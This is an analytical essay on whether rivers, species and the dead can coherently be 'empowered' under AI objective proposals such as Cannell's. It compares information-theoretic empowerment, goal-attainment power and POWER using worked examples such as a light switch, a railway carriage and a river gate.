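# Whether ecosystems, species and the dead can be empowered at all

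## The question and the objection

To empower someone is, roughly, to give them more power over what happens. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) also uses the word for a quantity that engineers can compute, and several researchers have proposed that an advanced AI system should aim to increase the power of others. Most of these proposals concern living human beings. At least one also covers animals, the earth and people who have died, which raises the prior question of whether these can have more or less power at all. This question is as much philosophical as technical, because the answer depends on what power is and what can hold it.

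Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, goes further. It argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed and accurate model of human values. The AI only needs to empower people, since almost anyone, whatever their ultimate goals, does better with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence (a thesis usually called "instrumental convergence"). It would predict possible futures, locate the other agents in them, estimate how much power those agents have, and steer towards the futures where the estimate is high. Late in the essay, Cannell asks whether such an AI would empower only humanity, or also aliens, animals, the earth, dead humans and fictional beings. He answers "Maybe yes". He thinks this depends on how widely the AI recognises agency, and that wider conceptions of agency are probably more robust in the long run.

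Cannell gives two reasons. The first is that people already extend their altruism to plants and to the earth itself, and some have acted as if they were pursuing the goals of the dead. This is good evidence that people care about such things, but rather weak evidence that anyone can empower them. A son who plants the orchard his late father wanted has achieved one of his father's goals, but he may not have given his father any power. The second reason is Cannell's definition of agents as systems whose actions can carry a great deal of information into future states of the world, from which he infers that agency is fairly easy to recognise. But he also holds that an agent's empowerment falls to zero as death comes near. If that is right, the dead seem to be the candidates that an AI built on his definition would be least likely to pick out.

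Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment below the essay. He doubted that an AI would simply pick up a robust concept of empowerment, because he did not have one himself. He had no idea, for example, how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower their pet turtle as much as possible. He thought the concept comes from everyday cases of humans empowering humans, which don't show how to extend it beyond them. He would rather have people write down a formula now and teach it to the AI with worked examples.

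The turtle is a mild case. It is alive, it wants food and warmth, and it can walk towards them, so a larger enclosure with a pond would seem to be a start at empowering it. Byrnes reported a gap in his own concept, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can empower a turtle. Cannell replied that serving a person's empowerment today amounts to serving their long-term values, whatever those are. That helps only where there are long-term values to serve, and it is in doubt whether a river has any.

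### Three senses of "empower"

Part of the difficulty is the verb *empower*, which now most commonly means giving people more ability to bring things about. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* defines it as giving somebody more control over their own life or situation. Social scientists also include choice and purpose in the meaning. *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer 1999), a paper on measuring women's empowerment, defines empowerment as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. One definition collected in the National Academies' *Women's Empowerment, Population Dynamics, and Socioeconomic Development* (2025) treats agency as a capacity for purposive action, with which people realise their preferences and choices. But scholars framed these definitions with people in mind, so the definitions alone cannot show that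 nothing else can be empowered.

Everyday usage does not settle the matter either. Merriam-Webster's entry for *empower* quotes a science magazine on drugs that "empower" acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, to work overtime, though nobody supposes that acetylcholine has purposes. This use may be a metaphor, or the verb may sometimes mean only "make more effective". In that weak sense, a flood uncontroversially empowers a river.

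In an older, legal sense, to empower is to give official authority, as when a client empowers an attorney to act on her behalf. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use to 1648. This kind of authority does not require its holder to want anything. A court, for example, has the power to impose sentences without having desires. A legislature could likewise confer rights on a river, but the river might be no more able to bring anything about than before.

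The formal sense of empowerment comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005). *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines an entity's empowerment as the largest amount of information, in bits, that it could send into later events through its actions. The paper describes the concept as applying to any sensorimotor apparatus, meaning anything equipped to sense and act. The definition does not refer to goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the quantity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals, which they consider arguably a key aspect of power. Their alternative, called goal-attainment power here, measures how many possible goals a person would reach, and how reliably, if the person pursued them.

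### The incoherence objection

There is a short argument against an answer as broad as Cannell's. It is about the ability to make things happen, not legal authority.

1. To empower X is to increase X's power over outcomes.
2. Such power needs options, goals that make the options matter, and continuing agency.
3. Rivers, species and the dead each lack at least one of these.
4. So nobody can empower rivers, species or the dead.
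5. An AI objective that includes them must therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for their power.
6. Nothing in the entity fixes the proxy, so the designer's choice of it is arbitrary.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4. Step 5 follows only if the objective must contain, for each entity, a number that the AI can raise or lower. Step 6 is a separate claim and the source of most of the practical concern. If it is true, an AI said to "empower the river" is in fact serving a preference of its designers.

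The philosophical argument depends mostly on premise 2. Its requirement of options is easy to defend, because an entity to which only one thing can happen has nothing to exercise power over. Its requirement of goals is harder to defend. A machine that can light any one of 1,024 lamps behind a wall has ten bits of empowerment in the formal sense, but if neither the machine nor anyone else cares which lamp is lit, one hesitates to call it powerful. This hesitation underlies Heitzig and Potham's complaint about the formal sense. Their own measure nonetheless requires less than premise 2 does. The AI they describe considers a wide set of goals a person might have, without knowing or guessing the actual ones, and models how the person would behave given each goal, so a person who is asleep or undecided still gets a score. But the measure does require an answer to the question "how would this entity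 act if it wanted that?" There is at least a rough answer for a turtle, but it is hard to say what an answer for a river would look like.

The test cases raise doubts about different parts of the argument. For a river, the doubtful part is premise 3's claim that it lacks options. Rivers flood or keep to their banks, and over centuries they change course, with large effects on everything downstream. The objector has to explain why these are things that happen to the river rather than things it does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings, because the bird's movement originates in the bird while the wall's originates elsewhere. A river in flood after heavy rain looks much more like the wall, though that depends largely on whether the rain counts as part of the river.

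The question of whether species have goals puts pressure on the same premise. Individual wolves want food and mates, but it is not obvious that the species *Canis lupus* wants anything. Cannell, however, treats agency as layered. The two hemispheres of a brain can be separate agents that normally work as one, and he counts corporations and other organisations as agents too. If a corporation can have goals beyond those of its employees, a species might have goals beyond those of its members. The obvious reply is that a corporation has procedures for making decisions and a species has none, but anyone who makes this reply must then explain why procedures matter so much.

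The dead are a problem for premise 2 itself. A woman who writes a will has goals and options, since she could leave her house to her niece or to a hospital. Her choice may determine what happens to the house for decades. She will be dead by then, but every action has its effects after the act, and nobody thinks an archer lacks power over where the arrow lands because she has already let go of the string. If power over an outcome requires the agent to exist at the time of the outcome, premise 2 needs an argument for that requirement. If the agent need only exist when she acts, the dead did have power over what is happening now, and the open question is whether anyone can still add to that power.

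A fourth difficulty applies to all these cases. Rivers, species and the dead can each have a representative, a person or body that acts in their name, and a client does gain power when an attorney negotiates well. On this view premise 3 could be true and step 4 false, because the representative supplies the missing capacity. A fair reply is that a river, unlike a client, cannot dismiss its representative. Step 6 is also open to challenge, at least for the dead, because a will is the person's own record of what should count as success.

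### Zero, undefined or many-valued

The word "cannot" in step 4 covers several different failures, and which of them is meant makes a large difference to the argument.

An entity's power can have a definite value of zero. On the measure of Heitzig and Potham, a person who can choose between *k* different goals and attain whichever they choose for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, so four goals give two bits and a single goal gives zero. A prisoner has zero power if everything she does in her cell leads to the same result. But her case doesn't support step 4, because someone could empower her simply by unlocking the door. An entity with zero power is impossible to empower only if its power would stay at zero whatever anyone did.

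Zero is also less of a natural floor than it seems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives an earlier version of the measure, which raises the probability of reaching each possible goal to a power (squaring is one suggested choice), adds the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely whatever a person does, and each is one possible goal. The sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and the person's power is −2 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's quantity is zero here, because the person's actions make no difference. The two measures assign different values to helplessness, but each gives a definite number.

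An undefined value is different from zero. A student who sat no examinations has no average mark, and recording a zero would treat her as if she had sat some and got every question wrong. Power is likewise undefined when a measure needs an input that the entity does not supply. Cannell's treatment of death includes both cases. He says that empowerment falls to zero as death approaches, but also that to compute an agent's empowerment over a stretch of future, the AI must first locate that agent in the future states it predicts. Someone who died in 1850 is not in those states, so their empowerment on this measure is undefined. The zero at death need not carry over to the years after it, because a quantity can approach zero at the edge of its range without having any value beyond that edge.

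A system might also have too many possible empowerment values. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They regard each choice as arbitrary. One can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A river might be only the water between the banks, or it might include the banks, the floodplain and the groundwater. Each boundary could give a valid empowerment value, and nothing about the river would give a reason to prefer one over another.

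This objection may also rule out empowering people. Abel and colleagues make their claim about agents in general, though they say that their argument is philosophical and a formal proof is still to come. One of their examples is a person holding a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. If having many admissible values made empowerment impossible, nobody could empower that person either. The objector's best course seems to be to ask whether power rises or falls, rather than what its exact value is. Unlocking the prisoner's door increases her power on any sensible way of drawing the boundary around her. But if a dam increased the river's power on one way of drawing its boundary and reduced it on another, and neither boundary was better justified, "empower the river" would give an AI no guidance. Whether real cases are like this has to be worked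 out case by case.

Steps 4 and 6 of the objection can both hold only if a river's power is undefined, meaning that it has no value at all. If the river's power is zero, step 6 is false, because the river itself fixes that number and no proxy is needed. If the river's power has many values, step 6 looks strong but step 4 is doubtful, since there may be some way to increase each of those values. An objector who supports step 4 by saying that rivers are powerless, and step 6 by saying that a river can be described in endless ways, has changed the meaning of "cannot" partway through the argument.

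### Power and protection

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether rivers, species or the wishes of the dead deserve protection, because none of its premises is about what anyone ought to protect. Getting from "nobody can empower it" to "an AI may disregard it" requires the further premise that only what can be empowered matters, which is hard to believe even about people. BroadAgenda, a University of Canberra publication, reports that Kabeer insists on distinguishing empowerment from changes in welfare, wellbeing and the standard of living, which she calls good things that are not necessarily about challenging power. A patient in a deep coma may be impossible to empower, but the nurses still have a duty to keep her clean and free of pain. Many countries also protect old cathedrals by law without assuming that a cathedral can be empowered.

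The inference also fails in the other direction. If the formal sense applies to anything that can sense and act, then a robotic vacuum cleaner gains a few bits of empowerment when its owner leaves the bedroom door open, even though nobody owes it an open door.

Power is usually worth having for the sake of something else. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) argues against Cannell that people want power as a means to things like friendship, beauty and fun, and that an AI that cared only about the means might discourage them from ever using it for those ends. He lists kittens among the ends because people value them, without considering how many options kittens have. A river could likewise be protected because people value it. It could also be protected for its own good, if rivers can fare well or badly regardless of their usefulness to anybody. Neither reason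 requires the river to have any power. A designer who fully accepts the incoherence objection can still forbid the AI to drain the river, using a rule about the water level rather than about what the river can do.

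## What formal measures of empowerment require

Premise 2 of the objection is that power over outcomes requires options, goals and continuing agency. A formula for power helps test this premise because we can see from its inputs what the formula can do without. The formula may still be a poor account of power, but anyone who holds that power without goals makes no sense has to explain what is wrong with a definition that gives definite answers without mentioning goals.

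### Information and a light switch

The definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave in 2005 comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

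I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about S′ that remains, on average, for someone who knows A.

Let A be the side of a light switch that a person presses, and S′ whether the light is on a second later. If the switch works and she presses each side half the time, the light is equally likely to be on or off (1 bit of uncertainty), and knowing which side she pressed removes all of it. The mutual information is 1 bit. If she always presses "on", the light is always on, there is no uncertainty to remove, and the mutual information is zero. Yet the switch works as well as before, and a measure of power should not fall just because she likes the light on. Empowerment therefore takes the maximum over all the ways in which she might act:

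Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′),

where p(a) is the probability that she takes action a. This maximum is the channel capacity from her actions to the light, as if the switch were a telegraph line. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, point out that the quantity concerns only potential influence. The calculation assumes that whatever chooses A is free to choose it.

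A perfect light switch gives 1 bit of empowerment. If one press in ten leaves the light in the wrong state, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after any press, and the capacity is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits. A disconnected switch gives 0, because pressing it doesn't affect the light.

The middle figure is low for a switch that works nine times in ten because nobody watching the lamp can tell a failed press from a press on the other side. If a failed press made the lamp flicker, the failures would be visible and the capacity would be 0.9 bits. If the lamp starts dark and a failed press on "on" leaves it dark, the capacity is 0.76 bits. The capacity therefore depends on how the switch fails as well as how often. A switch wired upside down, so that "on" always turns the light off, has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a perfect one.

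The definition also requires causation, not just correlation. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle to "fair" doesn't change the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore use the probability of S′ when someone *sets* A, which can differ from its probability when someone only observes A. Estimating the first probability from observations requires ruling out any common cause of A and S′, and any influence of S′ on A.

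### Four inputs, and no goal among them

To calculate an entity's empowerment, the user has to supply:

- an action variable, the quantity treated as the entity's to set;
- an outcome variable, in which its effects are read;
- a transition law, the probability of each outcome given each action and the present state;
- a horizon, how far ahead effects count.

The required inputs do not include a goal. In their survey, Salge and colleagues repeat some of the varied examples from the original work: money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees, and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. But the inputs are not always easy to find. Salge and colleagues add that the measure needs a clear interface between an agent and its world. A robot's body provides one, with its motors on one side and the room on the other. If a system has no clear interface, the person using the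 measure has to define one.

The outcome variable can be defined in two ways, and the choice matters for whether the dead can be empowered. The original definition measures effects at the agent's own sensors, so empowerment is influence that the agent could perceive. Heitzig and Potham describe the same quantity as a capacity between actions and states of the environment. The two descriptions give different results for someone who posts instructions to a distant country and never hears back, because she has considerable power over what happens there but no effect on anything she will ever see.

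Empowerment also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead it is measured. The field's first illustration was a maze in which an agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. When each action has only one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach. In the open, one step gives five squares, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences of moves, but many end on the same square, so there are only 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits. At the end of a blind corridor, one step gives 1 bit and two steps give 1.58. A longer horizon can also reverse a ranking. Over a few seconds, a person locked in a large hall can reach more places than a person in a small cell with an unlocked door, but over a day the person in the cell can reach far more.

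The transition law depends on the starting state, and therefore on who is assumed to know that state. Suppose a staircase switch reverses the light at each press. Someone who knows that the light is on can choose whether to turn it off, so her capacity is 1 bit. For someone who has no idea whether it is on, the light ends up on half the time whatever she does, so her capacity is zero. Salge and colleagues note that, on average, knowing more about the state never lowers the capacity.

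### Objective and subjective empowerment

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, distinguishes two versions of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of outcomes given actions. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, so it measures how much control the agent believes it has. The two figures get closer as the agent's beliefs become more accurate.

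Wilson and colleagues use the example of a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with equal odds of either arrangement, and the agent cannot leave an arm once it enters. It can also visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, the agent predicts the same result from going left or right, an even chance of cheese or shock, so it has only two distinguishable actions and 1 bit of empowerment. After visiting the cue, it has three distinguishable actions and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Once it is trapped in an arm, every action has the same result, which they describe as "effectively one action", so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An observer who could see the cheese from the beginning would have calculated the agent's empowerment as 1.58 bits before it moved.

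For an entity with no beliefs, subjective empowerment is undefined rather than zero, but objective empowerment may still have a definite value. Any claim that something without a mind has empowerment must therefore be about the objective kind.

The paper's second distinction is between potential and actual empowerment. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball almost anywhere, but because she wants to score, there is only one option she would choose. Her potential empowerment is therefore high and her actual empowerment low. Similarly, an agent that loves cheese always has zero actual empowerment in the maze, because its preferences fix what it will do at each stage. It would be odd to say that people lose power by making up their minds, which is a good reason to prefer the potential version. But that version relies on what Wilson and colleagues call the free choice assumption,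 that the action variable could take any of its values. This is a mild idealisation for the footballer, but for something that never chooses, whoever does the calculation simply stipulates it, and the formula does not test whether it is true.

A standard software version of the maze also reports the agent's position, so each action leads to different observations from the start, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller maze to avoid this. They also suggest counting only the observations about which the agent has preferences. That would exclude a lot of trivial influence, but the measure would then apply only to entities with preferences, which power requires according to premise 2.

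### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham's alternative starts from a family of possible goals, and treats each goal as the set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. For each goal *g* and present state *s*, the person has a capability C(s, g):

- C(s, g) = 1 if *g* already holds in *s*;
- C(s, g) = 0 if *s* is an end state in which *g* does not hold;
- otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g).

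Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation assumes that the person behaves as they would if they wanted *g*. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant attainment count for less. A goal that the person is sure to reach in two steps has C = γ². The person's power is then

W(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

summed over the possible goals. (W is the letter in the Heitzig and Potham paper of 2025. The 2026 version uses I, which here already stands for mutual information.) The exponent ζ (2 in the earlier example of four equally likely outcomes) is greater than 1, so that reliable attainment counts for more than uncertain attainment. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, is worth 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits.

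The 2026 paper derives this form from axioms. For example, renaming the goals or adding one the person cannot reach must make no difference, and a person's total power across two unconnected situations must be the sum of their powers in each. The axioms don't determine the discounted recursion, for which Heitzig and Potham say they made a pragmatic choice of the simplest form available.

With two goals (light on, light off) and no discount, the perfect light switch again gives 1 bit. The switch that fails one time in ten gives log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits. A disconnected switch gives 0 bits if the lamp stays dark, but −1 bit if the lamp comes on at random half the time.

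Two of the inputs have no counterpart in the formula for empowerment. The first is the model of how the entity would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham show its effect with a menu on which each item leads to a different outcome and the chooser sometimes picks the wrong one. If β measures how reliably she chooses, her goal-attainment power is highest when the menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. A menu of a thousand items would give her almost 10 bits of empowerment, but her goal-attainment power would be −1.4 bits, because she would pick the item she wanted only about one time in fifty.

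The second extra input is the family of goals. Since the measure adds up capabilities, anyone can raise the total by splitting one goal into several. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this danger, and in an appendix they propose making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The set of goals then depends on how the world is described, because a model that distinguishes more states has more goals. The measure was designed for people, and there is at least some evidence about what they tend to want and how they go about getting it.

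### How the two measures are related

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures through a third quantity. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, or how much an observer of the events could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

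floor set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to events ≤ empowerment.

The first inequality holds because an observer can guess a person's goal by looking at which goal came true. If people usually attain what they pursue, the guess is usually right, so the events must carry a good deal of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result, gives the minimum number of bits for a given success rate. The second inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through what the person does. Directed information counts the flow from actions to events step by step, which allows for people who react to what they see. The third inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, and the person's real behaviour is one of them.

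For the switch that fails one time in ten, all four quantities equal 0.53 bits if ζ = 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow ζ = 1, but the axioms of the 2026 paper exclude it. If ζ = 2, the floor drops to 0.30 bits and the other three quantities stay at 0.53.

The inequalities hold in only one direction, and the paper gives a counterexample to each of two ways of reversing them. In the first, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot decides which of two interfaces will respond to her. One is a board of seven toggles unrelated to any of her goals. At each step she can flip one toggle or none, which makes eight possibilities, so over three steps the board gives her 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment but doesn't let her attain any of her goals. The other interface lets her attain whichever goal she chooses, and gives her log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her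 empowerment would therefore give her the toggles. They are useless to her, like the machine with 1,024 lamps, but in this case the useless option also displaces a useful one.

The second counterexample has two goals. A good interface delivers the goal the person pursues nine times out of ten, and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. A scrambled interface works the same way, except that pursuing either goal delivers the other. An observer who knows about the scrambling learns as much about the person's goal from either interface, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both. But the person's chance of getting the goal she pursues falls from 90% to zero. The upside-down light switch is a simpler case, if nobody has told its user about the wiring.

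Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments to see how the quantities behave in situations not designed to make them differ. Each environment had 50 states, with eight actions and five outcomes per state, and the researchers treated every outcome as a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and the state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. As the researchers note, these figures probably overstate the agreement because the simulations contained no irrelevant toggles and no swapped goals. The simulations also covered only single-step decisions by a perfectly rational chooser.

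According to the paper, Anthropic's model Claude drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction, and the authors take full responsibility for the result. Claude's role is a reason for others to check the proofs, though the chain depends on well-known inequalities and anyone can check the small examples by hand.

If an entity's empowerment is zero, so is everything below it in the chain, and the entity cannot do better than chance at attaining any of a set of mutually exclusive goals, whatever those goals are. Zero empowerment is therefore strong evidence of powerlessness, even for someone who thinks that power is about goals. High empowerment is much weaker evidence of power, because all of it may come from toggles. If the entity has no goals, there is also no basis for calling a toggle relevant or irrelevant to it.

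### An entity with only one thing to do

The example here is a driverless carriage that rolls along a single track, through three stations, and stops at the last. Its only "action" is to roll on. The calculations below are this report's own applications of the published formulas, except where a paper is named as the source of a figure. The measures are defined for agents, and Heitzig and Potham's specifically for human beings, so an odd result for a carriage does not show a mistake in them.

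The carriage's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

For goal-attainment power, one needs to know how the carriage would behave if it wanted to reach the third station. There is an easy answer: exactly as it behaves now. Make each station a possible goal, with the carriage at the first, a discount of 0.9 and ζ = 2. The three capabilities are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the power is

log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.656) = 1.30 bits.

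The recursion in Heitzig and Potham's appendix, which treats every state as a goal, gives the same figure. The score is positive because the formula counts goals that would have come about anyway. By the same rule, a person who can walk into either of two rooms, and must stay in the one she picks, has log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.81) = 1.39 bits. With a fourth station on the line, the carriage would have a higher score than hers, at 1.58 bits.

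The result depends on the family of goals. If the goals are mutually exclusive outcomes, the value for a forced outcome is zero, as Heitzig and Potham state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also make the goals mutually exclusive, and their chain would fail otherwise. Putting the carriage's 1.30 bits into their formula for the floor gives 0.73 bits, so the floor would be higher than the empowerment, which is zero.

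A third measure gives a different answer. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) defines POWER as the best long-run reward an agent could get from its present state, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. (The definition leaves out the reward of the present state and rescales the rest to an average per step.) If the reward of each state is random and uniform between 0 and 1, the carriage has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward of wherever it happens to go. A choice between two permanent destinations would give 2/3, and a choice among three would give 3/4. The 0.5 is an artefact of the scale, since the carriage would score zero if rewards ranged from −1 to 1.

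The objection, however, is about whether anyone can *increase* an entity's power, so the level matters less than what would raise it. The carriage's empowerment stays at zero, and its POWER at 0.5, until somebody gives it a second action with a different result. Its goal-attainment power rises from 1.30 to 1.58 bits as soon as somebody builds another station. This score can also rise when the goals are mutually exclusive. If a faulty set of points sends the carriage to one of four sidings at random, its score is −2 bits, as for any four equally likely outcomes. A signalman who locks the points, so that the carriage always ends in the same siding, raises the score to zero. Heitzig and Potham read a negative score of this kind as a sign that the human is powerless and "nature" all-powerful, but the carriage has no control over where it ends up either before or after the points are locked.

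This measure is better understood as tracking power only where an entity's behaviour depends on its goal, because taken literally it implies that a railway carriage can be empowered. One could try to build this condition into the measure by subtracting the score that the entity would get if it behaved the same way whatever its goal. The carriage would then score zero, however long the line. For the person with two rooms, the subtraction leaves 0.53 bits if the comparison is with someone who always enters the same room, and 0.90 bits if it is with someone who picks a room at random, so the user of the measure must also choose which comparison to make.

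### What the measures need

None of these measures requires an actual goal, and none requires all three things listed in premise 2. An objector can fairly reply that the formulas take agency for granted, because they were devised with agents in mind, and that the words "action" and "pursue" imply the missing requirements. This seems right about "pursue", as the carriage shows. It is less clearly right about "action", since the carriage's empowerment comes out as zero, as the objector would expect, and we don't have to decide whether the carriage is an agent to get that result.

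Whether a formal measure of empowerment requires continuing agency depends on its outcome variable. If that variable is the state of the world, the entity has to exist when it acts, but the definition doesn't require it to exist afterwards. If the variable is the state of the entity's own sensors, the entity has to last until those sensors register the outcome.

| Measure | Options | Goals | Continuing agency |
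|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, effects read in the world | At least two with distinguishable results; otherwise zero | None | Only until the last action |
| Empowerment, effects read at the entity's own sensors (Salge and colleagues) | At least two with results that the entity could tell apart; otherwise zero | None | Until the outcome, because the sensors must still work |
| Goal revelation (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues) | At least two with distinguishable results; otherwise zero | A family of possible goals, and behaviour that differs between them | Only until the last action |
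| Goal-attainment power (Heitzig and Potham) | None: a forced path can score above zero | A family of possible goals, and a model of how the entity would pursue each | None in the formula, since the model may have the entity do nothing |
| POWER (Turner and colleagues) | None for a score of 0.5; at least two for more | A range of possible reward functions, and the best possible pursuit of each | Wherever there is still a choice to make |

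## Whether a river has options

Empowerment is zero for anything that lacks at least two actions with distinguishable results. A river can end up in different states, but it is less clear that the river acts to reach them. The answer depends on which variable we treat as the river's action, as an invented example shows.

The river crosses a flat plain, and at the end of each wet season its bed lies in one of four positions. For decades an operator has worked a gate at the head of the plain. Each of its four settings sends the bed to a different position, regardless of the flood's size. After engineers remove the gate as part of a restoration project, the flood determines where the bed ends up. Floods come in four sizes, and each size leads to a different position. The outcome variable is the bed's position at the end of the season, and the horizon is one season.

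One way to read the case is that the river does nothing at all. Gate settings and floods both happen to it, so the only "action" to list is being there, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 with or without the gate. (Strictly, if the river has no action variable, its empowerment is undefined rather than zero, but removing the gate doesn't increase it in that case either.)

Alternatively, we could treat the flow as the river's action. While the gate stood, the flow did not affect the bed's position, so the river's empowerment was zero. Without the gate, four flows lead to four different positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

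Someone might also count the river and the gate operator as one agent, much as an observer may count a stick as part of the person who holds it. The gate setting is then the agent's action. It has 2 bits until the engineers remove the gate, and none afterwards. (If the combined agent also got credit for the flow, it would have 2 bits in both periods.)

| The river's action | With the gate | Without the gate | Effect of the restoration |
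|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 bits | Neutral |
| The flow | 0 bits | 2 bits | Empowering |
| The gate setting, with the operator as part of the agent | 2 bits | 0 bits | Disempowering |

Goal-attainment power gives yet another result, because by this measure the restoration makes the river less powerful. Like the carriage with its four sidings, the river scores 0 bits while the operator keeps the bed in one place and −2 bits once four equally likely floods start to move it.

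An AI instructed to empower this river could justify removing the gate, keeping it or ignoring it. If the three readings in the table were equally good, the instruction would be useless for deciding what to do about the gate, so the next question is whether any reading is better than the others.

### Who sets the flow

A supporter of river restoration would want the second reading, but the full 2 bits require the four flood sizes to come equally often, because channel capacity is a maximum over ways of choosing the input. Suppose that in this climate the smallest flood comes in 70 years out of 100, the next in 20, the next in 8 and the largest in 2. Then only 1.23 bits of information pass from flood to bed each season. Gaining the other 0.77 bits would require changing those frequencies, which nothing in the river can do because the rain sets the flow.

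The problem gets worse if the climate dries out until only the smallest flood ever comes. The bed then stays in the same position for a century, but the capacity from flow to bed is still 2 bits, since a larger flood *would* move it. Counting inputs that never occur was a merit with the light switch, because a woman who always presses "on" could press "off" if she wanted to. For the river, "could" means that it could have rained harder, which is a fact about the weather.

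Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, give a similar worked example. They model a magnet as a grid of sites, each with its spin up or down, and treat each site as an agent that "decides" whether to flip. A site senses only its own energy, which depends on how many of its four neighbours it agrees with. If most of the neighbours point the same way, flipping and not flipping lead to opposite readings, and the site has 1 bit of empowerment. If the neighbours are split two against two, flipping changes nothing the site can sense, and it has no empowerment. Chen and Prokopenko stress that the calculation assumes an agent that is free to act, but the physics of the magnet fixes how often a site flips. Average empowerment is highest when the coupling between neighbours is strong, and sites then almost never flip. At a coupling strength of 1 (the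 critical point is about 0.44), one of their two update rules implies that a site in agreement with all four neighbours flips about once in 3,000 opportunities.

Chen and Prokopenko use the magnet to compare several measures on one simple system, not as evidence that atoms make choices. But the example does show that one can compute a positive empowerment for something with no control over its own "actions", because the formula needs only a variable that someone has labelled as an action.

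The second reading blurs the distinction between having effects and controlling them. A flood affects where the bed ends up, because a larger flood would have put it elsewhere. To control where the bed goes, something would also have to choose the size of the flood based on where each size would send the bed. The gate operator had this kind of control. She lost 2 bits in the restoration, since she could put the bed wherever she wanted and now she can't, but neither the river nor anyone else gained the ability she lost.

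A determinist will object that if outside causes disqualify the river, they should disqualify the operator too. Her choice of setting also has causes, in her brain, her training and her instructions, and those have causes that go back to before she was born. I think this is a good objection to any definition of control that requires an action to have no prior cause. We need a difference between the operator and the river that would remain even if both were fully determined.

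### Would the river act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions came to have different effects. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

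The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and sets off left or right, but one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so a mouse that sets off to the right gets it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that kept heading right would succeed only 30% of the time. A real mouse, given enough trials to notice the change, would start going left and get back to 70%.

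The gate operator passes the same test. If someone swapped the effects of settings 1 and 4, she would soon switch to the other setting. This is true even if her brain is deterministic, because the test is about what her behaviour depends on, not whether it has causes. So the determinist's objection fails against this way of drawing the line.

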